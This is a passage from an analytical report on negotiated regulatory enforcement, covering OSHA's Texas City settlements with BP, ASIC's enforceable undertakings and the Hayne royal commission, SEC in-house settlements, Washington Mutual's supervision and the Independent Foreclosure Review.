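The jury rule also covers only some sanctions. Common-law courts mostly awarded money, while orders to do something or to stop came from courts of equity, which sat without a jury. Regulators therefore have more freedom under *Jarkesy* to restrict what a firm may do, and firms often fear these restrictions most. The FCA can ban a person from working in finance or withdraw a firm's permission to operate, subject to review by the Tribunal, and its settlement discount doesn't apply to either sanction. A bank would worry more about losing that permission than about whether a fine is £18 million or £24 million.

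## How well has negotiated enforcement worked in workplace safety?

OSHA doesn't license factories, so it can't revoke a license when a company breaks a promise. Its settlements depend on fines, return visits and the company's willingness to do the work. The results are unusually well documented at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, because OSHA settled with the company there three times in seven years.

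### Three settlements at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire in one unit of BP's Texas refinery killed 15 contract workers and injured at least 170 other people. Six months later, OSHA cited BP for 303 willful violations and announced the same day that the company had already settled, according to EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005). BP admitted nothing but agreed to pay $21,361,500, then the largest penalty in OSHA's history. The settlement closed nine inspections.

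OSHA's *Settlement Agreement* dealt quickly with most of the citations. More than half of the fine was for electrical equipment that could set off an explosion. BP resolved 173 cited items by moving contractors' trailers and the electrical equipment attached to them away from the process units, and more than 100 others by keeping the damaged unit shut.

The slow and expensive work was in the audit. BP had to hire a process safety expert, whom OSHA could reject, to examine the whole refinery. The expert's list included two kinds of equipment that were later central to the dispute. These were pressure relief equipment, such as the valves that open before a vessel bursts, and safety instrumented systems, which detect a dangerous condition and automatically bring the process back to a safe state. BP promised to carry out "all feasible recommendations". If it thought one wasn't feasible, it had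 to explain why in writing, and if OSHA disagreed the two sides would "confer". The expert had a deadline for each report, but BP's only deadline for any repairs the expert recommended was the end of the agreement four years later. The audit items would count as corrected when BP notified OSHA that the experts had finished their work.

In June 2006 the auditor recommended that BP adopt an industry standard for safety instrumented systems. A year later OSHA inspectors found hazards similar to those behind the explosion, including an alleged willful failure involving pressure relief, and OSHA fined BP $92,000 (EHS Today, *OSHA Gets Heavy With BP's Texas City Plant*, 2007). Four more workers died at the refinery between July 2006 and October 2008, according to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*. Three died in a crushing, an electrocution and an accident with a front-end loader, which had little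 to do with the chemical processes that the auditor was reviewing. The fourth died when the top of a pressure vessel blew off.

OSHA began a full inspection of BP's compliance in May 2009, four months before the agreement ran out. On September 21, the day before the deadline, BP asked to modify the terms. BP (2012) says that it had by then completed about 660 required actions and that only five were in dispute, all of them about relief valves or safety control systems. OSHA refused the request. In October it issued 270 notices of failure to abate, with $56.7 million in penalties, and cited 439 new willful violations at $70,000 each, for another $30.7 million. The total of $87.43 million was four times the previous record.

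BP's five actions and OSHA's 270 notices appear to cover much the same unfinished work. OSHA found that BP had breached two provisions of the agreement and counted each instance separately. At the time, the law allowed a penalty of $7,000 for each day a violation remained uncorrected, and OSHA charged for 30 days, or $210,000 per notice.

- Two notices, one for each provision, would have cost BP 2 × $210,000 = **$420,000**.
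- The 270 notices came to **$56.7 million**. Government lawyers then found 29 duplicates, which left 241 notices and **$50.61 million**.

OSHA's fallback power at Texas City therefore depended almost entirely on how it chose to count violations. A threat of $420,000 would have been small compared with the cost of the repairs, for which BP later set aside $500 million. If a company's cost of capital is 5 percent a year, putting off $500 million of spending for a year saves it about $25 million, so even the record penalty only matched the savings from about two years of delay. That doesn't show that BP was stalling to save money. The company says it spent over $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at the refinery between 2005 and 2009, and OSHA accepted that it had made many improvements. But the 2005 agreement as written would have done little to deter a company that did want to stall.

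### The second agreement

BP contested the notices, then settled in August 2010 and paid the full $50.61 million. Companies rarely settle for the full penalty, and BP probably did so because OSHA was bargaining over the repairs, which were worth ten times as much. The US Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010) quotes OSHA's head, David Michaels, as saying that the deal went "far beyond" what the agency could normally get by having a company correct cited violations. OSHA's text of the second agreement consists largely of provisions that the first one lacked.

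| | 2005 agreement | 2010 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | "All feasible recommendations" of an audit that hadn't happened yet | Specified analyses of all 28 process units, on fixed schedules |
| Hazards awaiting repair | No general rule | Temporary protection begun within 72 hours; the gravest hazards reduced within 90 days, or the process shut down |
| Checking | BP certifies; OSHA may inspect | Outside verifiers report every quarter; OSHA may inspect without a warrant |
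| Money for repairs | No amount set | $500 million, and more if needed |
| Senior managers | An outside expert reviews communication about safety | The refinery chief's pay depends partly on meeting the deadlines; an executive takes OSHA's concerns to the board |
| Workers' union | Comments on the experts' reports | OSHA and BP consult it on the terms; it receives the verifiers' reports directly |

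The rule on temporary protection probably mattered most to people working at the refinery. A permanent fix to a pressure relief system can often be installed only when the unit shuts down for major maintenance, which may be years away. The first agreement let BP decide how to protect workers until then. Under the second, BP had to tell OSHA within 24 hours of confirming one of the most serious hazards, and could keep the process running past the 90 days only if OSHA didn't object to its alternative plan.

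BP chose and paid the verifiers, which would normally be a reason to doubt them, but several terms limited the problem. OSHA could reject any nominee, and the verifiers sent their reports to OSHA, BP and the union at the same time. The 2005 expert had instead reported to BP, which then had ten days to pass the report on. The verifiers checked a random 10 percent of most of the work and every case involving the gravest hazards.

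OSHA also made concessions. It couldn't ask a court to enforce the agreement until it had gone through a written dispute, a face-to-face meeting and mediation, and it couldn't end the agreement before March 2011. Many of the installation dates fell after the agreement expired in March 2012, and for those OSHA accepted a weaker sanction. It agreed not to use failure-to-abate notices, which had produced the $50.61 million, but it could still issue a new citation. If it did so over the safety instrumented systems, BP would have to prove that meeting the date was infeasible.

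In July 2012, after verification inspections, OSHA determined that BP had corrected all of the failure-to-abate violations. That month the two sides also settled 409 of the 439 willful citations for $13,027,000, according to the US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. BP paid about 45 percent of the $28.63 million (409 × $70,000) that OSHA had originally asked for. Part of the discount corrected OSHA's mistakes. OSHA had withdrawn 110 of the citations after BP produced documents showing that some of the equipment was out of service, met good engineering practice or fell outside the standard. BP paid about 62 percent of the original penalties for the other 299. Part of the discount was a bargain, in which OSHA replaced 211 willful citations with 126 citations in less severe categories. The 30 citations left unsettled involved a technical dispute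 over how much pressure a relief valve's inlet may lose.

Jordan Barab, OSHA's deputy head, concluded that "enforcement works" and said that BP's safety had "significantly improved" after the 2009 inspection and fines, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *BP to pay $13 million for safety violations at Texas refinery*. Barab was judging his own agency's work. Still, BP finished work under the second agreement that it hadn't finished under the first. It is unclear how much of this was due to the better terms, to a penalty more than twice as large, or to BP knowing that OSHA would come back and check. The evidence also comes from a single refinery, with nothing to compare it to.

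### Inspections and publicity

Two economic studies have comparison groups, and they are the best causal evidence on OSHA-style enforcement. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson used the fact that California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. They paired each of 409 randomly inspected firms in high-injury industries with an uninspected firm in the same industry and region, then tracked both groups from 1996 to 2006 and compared how much each changed. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the groups and any trend they share.

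After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or the firm's chance of survival. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence "moderate". California picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from, so they built the comparison group themselves. That group might have included firms that the agency selected but didn't visit. The two groups had similar injury records before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

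The second study examines how other workplaces respond when OSHA publicizes a penalty. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices issued a press release whenever a penalty exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region (two regions had started in 2002). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared the neighbors of workplaces fined just above the cutoff with the neighbors of those fined just below it. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a firm fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that only the first is likely to appear in the local paper, so a difference between their neighbors is probably due to the press release.

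The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's penalty, other workplaces in the same sector and within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations at later inspections. An inspection typically cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent, so publicity about a neighbor's penalty seems to have had a larger effect. The effect weakened with distance, but Johnson (2022) still found it up to 50 kilometers away. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same compliance as one press release. Injuries also fell.

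Neither study measures the effect of settlement. The 9.5 percent figure from California is an average over every inspection, whether it ended with no citation, a paid fine, an informal deal or a long contest, so it includes any benefit or harm from settling but doesn't isolate it. To do that, a researcher would have to compare firms that settled with similar firms that went to a hearing over similar violations. A simple comparison of the two groups would mislead because firms choose whether to settle, and those that contest may have weaker violations or worse managers.

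Johnson's result still bears on how a regulator should settle. OSHA's cutoff applied to the penalty it issued, before any negotiation. If other employers react to the first number they read, a later discount reduces this deterrence only slightly. A regulator that keeps a case confidential until it has settled, as the FCA usually does, can announce only the reduced figure. This seems likely to weaken the effect, but nobody has tested it.

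### Undertakings in Australia and New Zealand

Enforceable undertakings are a closer test of negotiation than inspections, because the firm's promise replaces the prosecution entirely. Under the safety laws that most Australian states share, a firm can offer an undertaking even after the regulator has charged it, and the regulator drops the case if it accepts the offer. The regulator has to publish its reasons for accepting, which OSHA doesn't have to do for an informal settlement. New Zealand's 2015 safety law works in much the same way and doesn't allow undertakings for reckless conduct, the most serious offense.

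In a 2008 article on Queensland, Richard Johnstone and Michelle King examined whether such undertakings can bring about "systematic compliance", meaning that a firm changes how it manages safety instead of just repairing the machine that injured someone. Queensland has encouraged this by expecting a firm to offer benefits to its workers, its industry and the wider community, which a court that could only impose fines could not obtain. For example, a firm might pay for training that its competitors can also use.

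Tess Hardy and John Howe's 2013 article *Too Soft or Too Severe?* examines the Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal agency that polices wages. An undertaking can be too soft, because it spares a serious offender a conviction, or too severe, because the regulator can press a small employer to promise more than a court would have ordered. In one respect, results are easier to check for wages than for safety, since an inspector can confirm that workers got their back pay, but no one can observe an accident that a new training program prevented.

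This research shows what undertakings contain and how regulators use them, but not how many injuries they prevent. Regulators accept undertakings from firms that seem willing to reform, and those firms might have improved after a prosecution too. There is therefore good evidence that undertakings secure promises a fine could not, but only weak evidence that those promises make work safer. Texas City shows that a firm's promises do not always lead to safer work.

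### Piper Alpha and Upper Big Branch

A regulator can also fail before it reaches a settlement. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for getting oil out of the North Sea and also supervised the safety of the workers. W. G. Carson, a sociologist, argued in *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982) that the government's hurry to get the oil had shaped safety enforcement from the start. Officials knew about safety breaches, tolerated them and rarely prosecuted.

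Six years later, on July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. An inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the department's inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety, and that it had too few inspectors, who were poorly trained and led. He recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991.

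Cullen's findings support Carson only in part. They show that the inspections were poor, but a shortage of staff can cause poor inspections without any conflict of interest. The shortage and the conflict may have had the same cause, though, because a department that wanted production had little reason to spend money on inspectors who might interrupt it. Cooperation between an inspector and a firm does much less good when the inspector couldn't have found the problem.

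The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American mines, issued more than 500 citations and orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in 2009. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, contested many of the penalties. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners.

Mine safety law is stronger than OSHA's in that a company must fix a hazard even while it contests the citation. Its weakness was in the tougher sanctions. If a mine shows a "pattern of violations", inspectors must order miners out of the affected area each time they find another significant violation, until the company corrects it. For a mine owner, losing production is far worse than a fine. But MSHA counted only final violations when it screened for patterns, and a contested violation wasn't final until the case ended. After Congress raised mine penalties in 2006, companies contested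 many more of them, and by 2010 the tribunal that hears these cases had a backlog of thousands. A company could therefore postpone the orders by contesting a citation it expected to lose, for the price of some legal work.

Contested violations and a computer error both helped Upper Big Branch avoid pattern status. MSHA admitted after the explosion that the error had kept the mine off a list for a warning about its record. Pattern status might not have prevented the disaster, since inspectors had already ordered miners out of parts of the mine dozens of times. In 2013, MSHA changed the rule so that it no longer has to wait for violations to become final. OSHA still has a similar problem, since its rule on repeat violations counts only final orders.

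### How little say workers have

Workers bear the risk if a safety settlement is weak, but American law gives them few ways to object. They can join the informal conference between OSHA and the employer and challenge the deadline for fixing a hazard, but they can't contest the size of the penalty or how the violation is classified, or make OSHA continue a case it wants to drop.

The Supreme Court settled that last point in *Cuyahoga Valley Railway Co. v. United Transportation Union* (1985). OSHA had cited a railway, which contested the citation, and the union joined the case. The government then decided that a different agency was responsible for the railway's safety and moved to withdraw the citation. The union objected, and a federal appeals court held that the Review Commission could consider its objection. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing oral argument. It reasoned that Congress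 had made the Secretary of Labor the prosecutor, and that letting a union keep a case going would give the union that role.

A reasonable argument for this rule is that an agency unable to drop a weak case can't decide where to use its lawyers' time, and an employer won't pay much for a settlement that a third party can undo. The drawback is that workers have influence only when the agency or the employer allows it. In 2005 the steelworkers' union at Texas City could comment on the audit, but only OSHA and BP signed the agreement, and OSHA then served the union with a copy. The law on workers' rights was the same in 2010, but according to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*, union representatives attended the meetings that year and the parties consulted them on the terms.

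Johnson's results suggest that this influence matters. Press releases had a much larger effect where unions were strong, and according to the American Economic Association's summary, they led to no improvement where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers bargaining leverage, which unions help them use. If that is right, employers should be more likely to comply with a settlement that workers know about and can monitor than with one they never see, although nobody has measured this directly for settlements.

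### Penalties since 2025

OSHA's maximum penalties haven't changed since January 2025. They normally rise with inflation each year, but the calculation requires the October consumer price index, which wasn't published in 2025 because of the government shutdown. OSHA (2026) confirmed in May that the maximums remain $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeat one. The maximum for failure to abate is $16,550 a day, generally for at most 30 days, or $496,500 per item. At that rate, the 241 notices at Texas City would come to about $120 million and two notices to less than $1 million, so the total still depends heavily on how OSHA counts violations.

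Most employers pay far less than the maximum. In July 2025 the US Department of Labor (2025) extended its largest reduction, 70 percent, from businesses with up to 10 employees to those with up to 25. It doubled the reduction for a clean record to 20 percent, and set out a 15 percent reduction for employers who act on a hazard immediately. OSHA applies the reductions one after another. For a company with 20 employees, a clean record and a serious violation of the highest gravity:

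- Before July 2025, the penalty was $16,550 × 0.4 × 0.9 = **$5,958**.
- It is now $16,550 × 0.3 × 0.8 = **$3,972**, a third less, before any reduction for a quick fix and before any negotiation.

The change may also reduce publicity. This company would once have reached the $40,000 cutoff in Johnson's study with seven such violations, and would now need eleven. Publicity would fall most for small firms, whose neighbors might otherwise have read about them. Area directors can refuse the reductions in the worst cases, including those involving a death, an unreported amputation or unpaid past penalties.

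Another rule in the penalty manual gives employers a reason to bargain over how a citation is classified as well as over the fine. If a settlement withdraws a serious citation or reclassifies it as "other-than-serious", OSHA no longer counts it against the employer's clean record. Suppose a company with 50 employees, which gets a 30 percent reduction for its size, later commits a different serious violation of the highest gravity. If its earlier citation became final as a high-gravity serious one, OSHA adds 20 percent, for a penalty of $13,902. If a settlement downgraded the earlier citation and the record is otherwise clean, OSHA subtracts 20 percent, for a penalty of $9,268. An area director who downgrades a citation in return for a quick repair is therefore also reducing the penalty in the employer's next case, and the settlement doesn't show that reduction.

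The threat behind all of these bargains depends on inspections. It took a six-month inspection to establish that BP hadn't kept its 2005 promises. A letter from Democratic senators, described in Jones Walker's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*, reports 20 percent fewer inspections and 42 percent fewer findings of willful violations in April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The senators oppose the administration's policy, but they cite OSHA's own statistics. OSHA lost more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025, and its head, David Keeling, has said it aims to fill 180 vacancies.

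## How well has negotiated enforcement worked in finance?

Harm in finance is mostly lost money, so a settlement with a bank should be easier to judge than one with a factory. A regulator can count what customers got back, measure how long they waited, and check whether the firm broke the law again. Regulators usually argue that settlements return money sooner than a court would and free staff for more cases. Critics answer that a bank that can settle cheaply will treat the payment as a cost of doing business. Australia has the best records for testing both claims, because its securities regulator has negotiated promises from firms since 1998 and a public inquiry later examined how it did so.

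### ASIC's undertakings

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) supervises companies, financial markets and financial services. When it suspects that a firm has broken the law, it can accept an enforceable undertaking instead of going to court. *An empirical analysis of the use of enforceable undertakings* (Bird and colleagues, 2016) covers 414 undertakings that ASIC accepted between July 1998 and December 2015, or about 24 a year. It records who gave each undertaking, what the misconduct was and what the firm or individual promised to do about it. The study shows how ASIC used undertakings, but not whether the firms and individuals behaved better afterwards.

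The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of Enforceable Undertakings* (2015) reviewed 53 ASIC undertakings from January 2012 to June 2014. It concluded that the promises generally fitted the misconduct, and that in 83 percent of cases the files contained enough to defend the choice of an undertaking over other options. But ASIC had never measured whether undertakings improved compliance, and its records were incomplete, with the final approval documented in only 53 percent of cases.

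The auditors also found that 30 of the undertakings required an outside expert to check whether the firm was keeping its promises. Thirteen of those left out ASIC's right to approve the expert, the expert's instructions, or both. ASIC had good reason to want that right, because it had rejected the firm's first choice in four of the ten cases where the files showed it considering whether the expert was suitable.

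The auditors found no sign that ASIC treated big firms differently from small ones. However, they reviewed only undertakings, so they would have missed cases where a big firm got an undertaking but a small one would have been taken to court.

After the audit, ASIC commissioned a pilot study from researchers at the University of New South Wales. Nehme, Anderson and colleagues completed it, as *The General Deterrence Effects of Enforceable Undertakings*, in 2018. They asked whether one firm's undertaking changes how its competitors behave. They chose four undertakings from 2016, given by an insurer, a financial planner and two lenders, and invited firms in the same lines of business to take part. They interviewed 32 people: 15 from competing firms, seven professional advisers, five consumer advocates and five ASIC officers.

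Eleven of the 15 competitors said that undertakings deterred misconduct or were likely to. They wanted to avoid the cost, the bad publicity and having outsiders in the business. Of the seven advisers, who had helped firms negotiate undertakings or comply with them, only three agreed.

This is weak evidence of deterrence, as the researchers acknowledge. The sample was tiny and the firms had volunteered. A firm that ignores enforcement news probably wouldn't accept an invitation to discuss it, and the invitation may have prompted some firms to read up on undertakings. Some interviewees described what an undertaking ought to do rather than what they had seen it do, and an interviewee could say they had taken an undertaking into account without having changed anything. The study does show that competitors notice undertakings, which deterrence requires.

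### The Hayne commission

Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, reached a much harsher verdict. In 2018 he led a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, into misconduct by banks, insurers and pension funds. According to figures from his interim report, quoted in Investor Daily's *ASIC may just be the best deal maker in town*, ASIC started 1,102 proceedings and accepted 194 undertakings between January 2008 and May 2018, but only 10 of the proceedings were against major banks.

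In the Financial Services Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2019), Hayne complained that ASIC's starting point appeared to have been "How can this be resolved by agreement?" One of his examples was the insurer AAI. ASIC believed AAI's advertising for a policy was misleading and sent it four infringement notices, which are small fixed penalties that a firm can pay to close a matter without going to court. AAI paid A$43,200, about one ten-thousandth of the A$426 million in premiums the policy had brought in that year. AAI never accepted that the advertising was misleading, and one of its executives testified that the general view was to pay the penalty and move on.

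Hayne had a similar objection to undertakings. The firm often acknowledged only that ASIC had "concerns", so neither the firm nor its competitors could be sure that the conduct had been illegal. Sometimes the firm also made a "community benefit payment", but this was far less than the penalty ASIC could properly have asked a court to impose, according to the interim report quoted in The Conversation's *Banking Royal Commission's damning report*.

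Negotiation wasn't always quick either. Several of Australia's biggest financial firms had charged customers for ongoing financial advice they never received. ASIC announced an investigation in April 2015 but didn't accept undertakings from two of the banks, ANZ and Commonwealth Bank, until April 2018, a few days before Hayne began hearing evidence on the subject. ASIC and the firms had negotiated at length over how the firms would calculate repayments. Hayne found that some firms may have kept charging the fees until his hearings exposed the practice. He argued that the firms could hardly have kept denying wrongdoing if a court had already ruled against them.

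Another explanation for the weak deals is that, until March 2019, ASIC could not seek a penalty for breaches of section 912A of the Corporations Act, which requires licensed firms to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Sean Hughes, then an ASIC commissioner, said in a speech that many of ASIC's recent undertakings had involved this section (Hughes (2019), in *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*). In the bargaining model, the fine *F* was therefore zero, so a firm would pay no more than its own legal costs plus the value it placed on avoiding bad publicity. ASIC could threaten to take away a firm's license, but a threat to close a major bank over advice fees would not have been credible.

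That probably explains some of the weak deals, but not all. Other financial laws carried penalties, and ASIC's written policies had always allowed it to be tougher, so Hayne blamed its culture. He considered giving a separate agency the power to sue, but decided to let ASIC try to change first.

### "Why not litigate?"

In October 2018, after Hayne's interim report, ASIC adopted "Why not litigate?" as its new approach. Hughes explained that once ASIC was satisfied that a firm had probably broken the law and that pursuing the case was in the public interest, its officials had to ask why they shouldn't go to court. He said this did not mean suing first or suing every time. ASIC also put its enforcement staff in a separate office from the staff who deal with firms day to day. The government gave it A$404 million over four years, and Parliament raised the maximum civil penalty for a company to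 A$525 million.

Critics thought this went too far. An article published by the University of Sydney (2019) accepted that ASIC had been too soft, but predicted that litigation would clog the courts, enrich lawyers and make firms more guarded with the regulator. ASIC lost some early cases. A judge dismissed its case against Westpac over how the bank checked whether borrowers could afford their loans, and the High Court ruled against ASIC by four judges to three over credit that a shopkeeper gave to Aboriginal customers in remote South Australia. Hughes defended bringing such cases on the grounds that judges can clarify the law, which an undertaking never does.

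Undertakings nearly disappeared. Hilder and Doherty (2021), in *ASIC clarifies its stance on EUs*, give these figures:

| Year to June | Civil cases completed | Undertakings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25 | 10 |
| 2021 | 43 | 2 |

The number of cases ASIC completed rose from 35 to 45 after it stopped settling, although it should have fallen if settlements free staff for other cases. This doesn't refute the argument, since ASIC also had much more money and some of the cases it completed in 2021 must have started years earlier. But it does show that a regulator can go to court far more often and keep completing cases if it has enough funding.

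ASIC used the slogan "why not litigate" for less than three years. In August 2021 the government issued a statement of its expectations for ASIC that put economic recovery first, and the agency's next corporate plan dropped the slogan, according to Clayton Utz's *ASIC's new Corporate Plan*. ASIC's new leaders insisted that it would keep suing, according to Ashurst's *The Evolution of ASICs Enforcement Approach*. Three months later ASIC adopted a version of one of Hayne's main proposals, under which it would generally accept an undertaking as the final resolution of a case only if the firm admitted breaking specific laws.

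ASIC has mostly kept its word about suing. It accepted five undertakings in the second half of 2025 (ASIC's *Summary of enforcement outcomes*), and filed 23 new civil cases in the same period. In the year to June 2026, courts ordered A$830 million in civil penalties at its request, as ASIC (2026) reports. (More than a third of that was a single order against Union Standard, a trading firm that collapsed in 2020, so the government may collect much less.)

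Many of these cases are still negotiated in part. The firm admits the facts and agrees on a penalty with ASIC, but a judge then decides in public whether the penalty is right. This keeps some of the speed of a settlement and addresses Hayne's complaint that nobody could tell whether the conduct was illegal. Big banks have also continued to make early admissions to ASIC, which suggests that the worry about lawsuits making firms guarded was overdone.

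Hayne believed that deterrence depends on "visible public denunciation and punishment", but research on corporate crime supports him only partly. Nehme and colleagues summarize a review of 58 studies, which found that inspections and other regulatory work reduced offending, while punishment on its own had no significant effect. A mixture of approaches seemed to work best. But they also describe a study that matched 302 listed companies that had committed fraud with 302 that hadn't, and found that seeing a similar company punished deterred companies.

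### ANZ's record

ANZ, one of Australia's four biggest banks, has settled with ASIC repeatedly. In March 2017 it gave an undertaking to improve controls in its foreign exchange business. That November it agreed to pay A$50 million in penalties, costs and a contribution to a consumer protection fund to settle a case about attempts to manipulate the bank bill swap rate, a benchmark used to set the interest on many loans. The undertaking about advice fees followed in 2018.

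Then in 2023 ANZ helped the Australian government to sell A$14 billion of bonds, and traded in a way that ASIC estimates cost the government up to A$26 million. It also overstated its bond trading to the government by billions of dollars over nearly two years. Both 2017 settlements had involved the same side of the bank. Meanwhile, the retail side had failed to refund fees charged to thousands of dead customers, failed to reply to hundreds of customers in financial hardship, and paid tens of thousands of savers less interest than it had promised.

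ANZ admitted all of this and agreed to pay A$240 million. In December 2025 the judge added A$10 million for the false bond figures, bringing the total to A$250 million, as ANZ confirmed. He said penalties were "not to be regarded as a cost of doing business", according to ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ* (2025). ASIC (2026) counts 11 civil penalty cases against the bank since 2016.

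ANZ's undertakings clearly didn't reform it, but that count of 11 also weakens Hayne's argument, because court cases didn't reform it either. One explanation is that the penalties were too small. The advice fee and foreign exchange undertakings cost ANZ very little, while the 2025 penalty for the bond sale alone was A$80 million. If ANZ gained the whole A$26 million that the government lost, a penalty of that size makes the conduct unprofitable as long as the bank expects ASIC to catch it at least a third of the time. Another is that the wrong people pay. As Hughes pointed out, a fine reduces shareholders' dividends and hardly affects the executives who let the company break the law.

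One bank's case isn't enough to tell how often settlements fail, though. A bank with millions of customers will break some rules whatever its regulator does, and ASIC has probably looked harder at ANZ because of its record. As with OSHA's settlements, nobody seems to have compared the firms that settled with similar firms that lost in court.

### American settlements leave the courtroom

The US moved in the opposite direction. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally had to sue in court to seek a penalty from anyone who wasn't in a registered business, such as a broker. The act let it seek penalties from anyone in its own proceedings, and settlements soon moved there too. The SEC filed 60 percent of its settlements in court between 2007 and 2012, but only 17 percent in 2015, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Public Interest in Public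 Securities Settlements*, which summarizes an article by the law professor Urska Velikonja.

Velikonja worries that nobody outside the SEC now checks most of these deals. The five commissioners who authorized the investigation also approve the settlement. They have a limited budget and feel pressure to report record numbers of cases, both of which a judge can ignore. She accepts that there are benefits, since the SEC's own judges know the subject and the SEC typically decides a case within 300 days, while a federal court can take years.

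A judge can sometimes secure a stronger settlement. In 2009 Bank of America agreed to pay the SEC $33 million for allegedly failing to tell its shareholders about bonuses at Merrill Lynch, which it was buying. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the deal because the shareholders, who were the alleged victims, would be paying the fine for the managers who had misled them. Five months later he reluctantly approved a new settlement of $150 million, with changes to how the bank was run. Most reviews achieve far less. The judge in the ANZ case changed the agreed penalty by only 4 percent, and since the appeals court ruling in the Citigroup case, American judges have had little room to reject a settlement. So the public probably lost less protection from the move out of court than one would infer from the drop from 60 to 17 percent.

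The SEC continued to settle cases in-house after the *Jarkesy* ruling, because a firm that settles can waive its right to a jury. In the year to September 2024, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions, of which 431 were new cases rather than follow-ups or actions over late filings, and obtained orders for $8.2 billion. More than half of that money came from one case that went to trial, against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs. The next year, which included the change of president, the SEC brought 56 cases against listed companies and their subsidiaries, according to the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. That was 30 percent fewer than the year before. If settlements freed staff to bring more cases, the effect was small compared with that of who was running the agency.

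### Washington Mutual

Bank supervisors negotiate even more informally than securities regulators. Examiners write up a problem, the bank's managers promise to fix it, and the examiners check at the next visit. If that fails, the supervisor can ask for a board resolution or a memorandum of understanding, which is a written agreement that courts can't enforce and the public normally doesn't see. A formal cease-and-desist order is the next step up.

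Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion in assets, was the largest savings bank in the US. Its supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that Congress later abolished. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed the agency's files and emails for its 2011 report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The subcommittee found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. Many involved its lending, which was very risky. By the end of 2007, the bank had made about 90 percent of its home equity loans without verifying the borrower's income.

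The managers kept promising to do better, and OTS kept accepting their promises. It rated the bank as fundamentally sound until February 2008. In March it obtained a resolution from the bank's board, but it didn't get the bank to sign a memorandum of understanding about its wider problems until September 7. Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in the middle of that month. On September 25, in what is still the largest bank failure in American history, regulators seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion.

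ASIC could say that the law gave it no penalty to threaten firms with, but OTS could have ordered the bank to change how it lent and chose not to. The Senate investigators concluded that the agency had held back because the bank was profitable. One official complained in an email that it was hard to justify doing more than nagging while the loans weren't causing losses. This is a particular weakness of persuasion in banking, because bad loans often look profitable for years. While profits are high, the bank has little reason to listen to its examiners, and once the losses appear, an order may come too late to help.

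Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 percent of OTS's fee income, and the head of OTS called the bank's chief executive his largest constituent in an email. That looks like capture, though an agency that had misjudged the housing market might have behaved in much the same way. A formal order might not have saved the bank, since house prices fell across the country, but an order in 2005 or 2006 would have stopped it from making some of the worst loans.

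### The Independent Foreclosure Review

After the housing crash, American regulators discovered that large mortgage companies had been repossessing homes with false or unchecked paperwork. In April 2011 they issued consent orders against 14 of these companies, most owned by banks. Each company had to hire an independent consultant to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, identify the borrowers the company had harmed, and calculate what it owed them. The companies chose and paid the consultants, subject to the regulators' approval.

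The regulators had set an ambitious goal of compensating each borrower for the actual harm. More than four million borrowers were eligible for a review, and about half a million asked for one. Twenty months later, the consultants had charged the banks nearly $2 billion, and no borrower had received any money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the complexity of the reviews, vague guidance, and regulators who did too little to make sure the consultants all applied the same standards.

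In January 2013 the regulators abandoned most of the reviews and negotiated payments instead. Thirteen companies eventually agreed to provide more than $9 billion, with about $3.6 billion in cash for 4.2 million borrowers and the rest in other help, such as reducing what people owed. Since most of the reviews were unfinished, the regulators grouped borrowers by what had happened to their loans and paid everyone in a group the same amount, whether or not the bank had made an error. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and averaged about $860. A family that had wrongly lost its home could get much less than it had lost.

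The regulators argued that the deal would get money to borrowers sooner than finishing the reviews, and they were right. The first checks went out in April 2013. But the regulators' own first settlement had caused the delay. If the consultants' fees had gone to borrowers instead, the cash payments would have been more than 50% larger. The banks probably didn't mind much, because the deal ended the search for errors before anyone had a full count.

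Letting a firm pay the person who checks its work can be reasonable. BP paid the verifiers at Texas City, but OSHA had specified what they were to check. The consultants who reviewed the foreclosures, by contrast, had to decide what counted as harm for hundreds of thousands of people, under instructions that kept changing.

### Money sooner, and more cases

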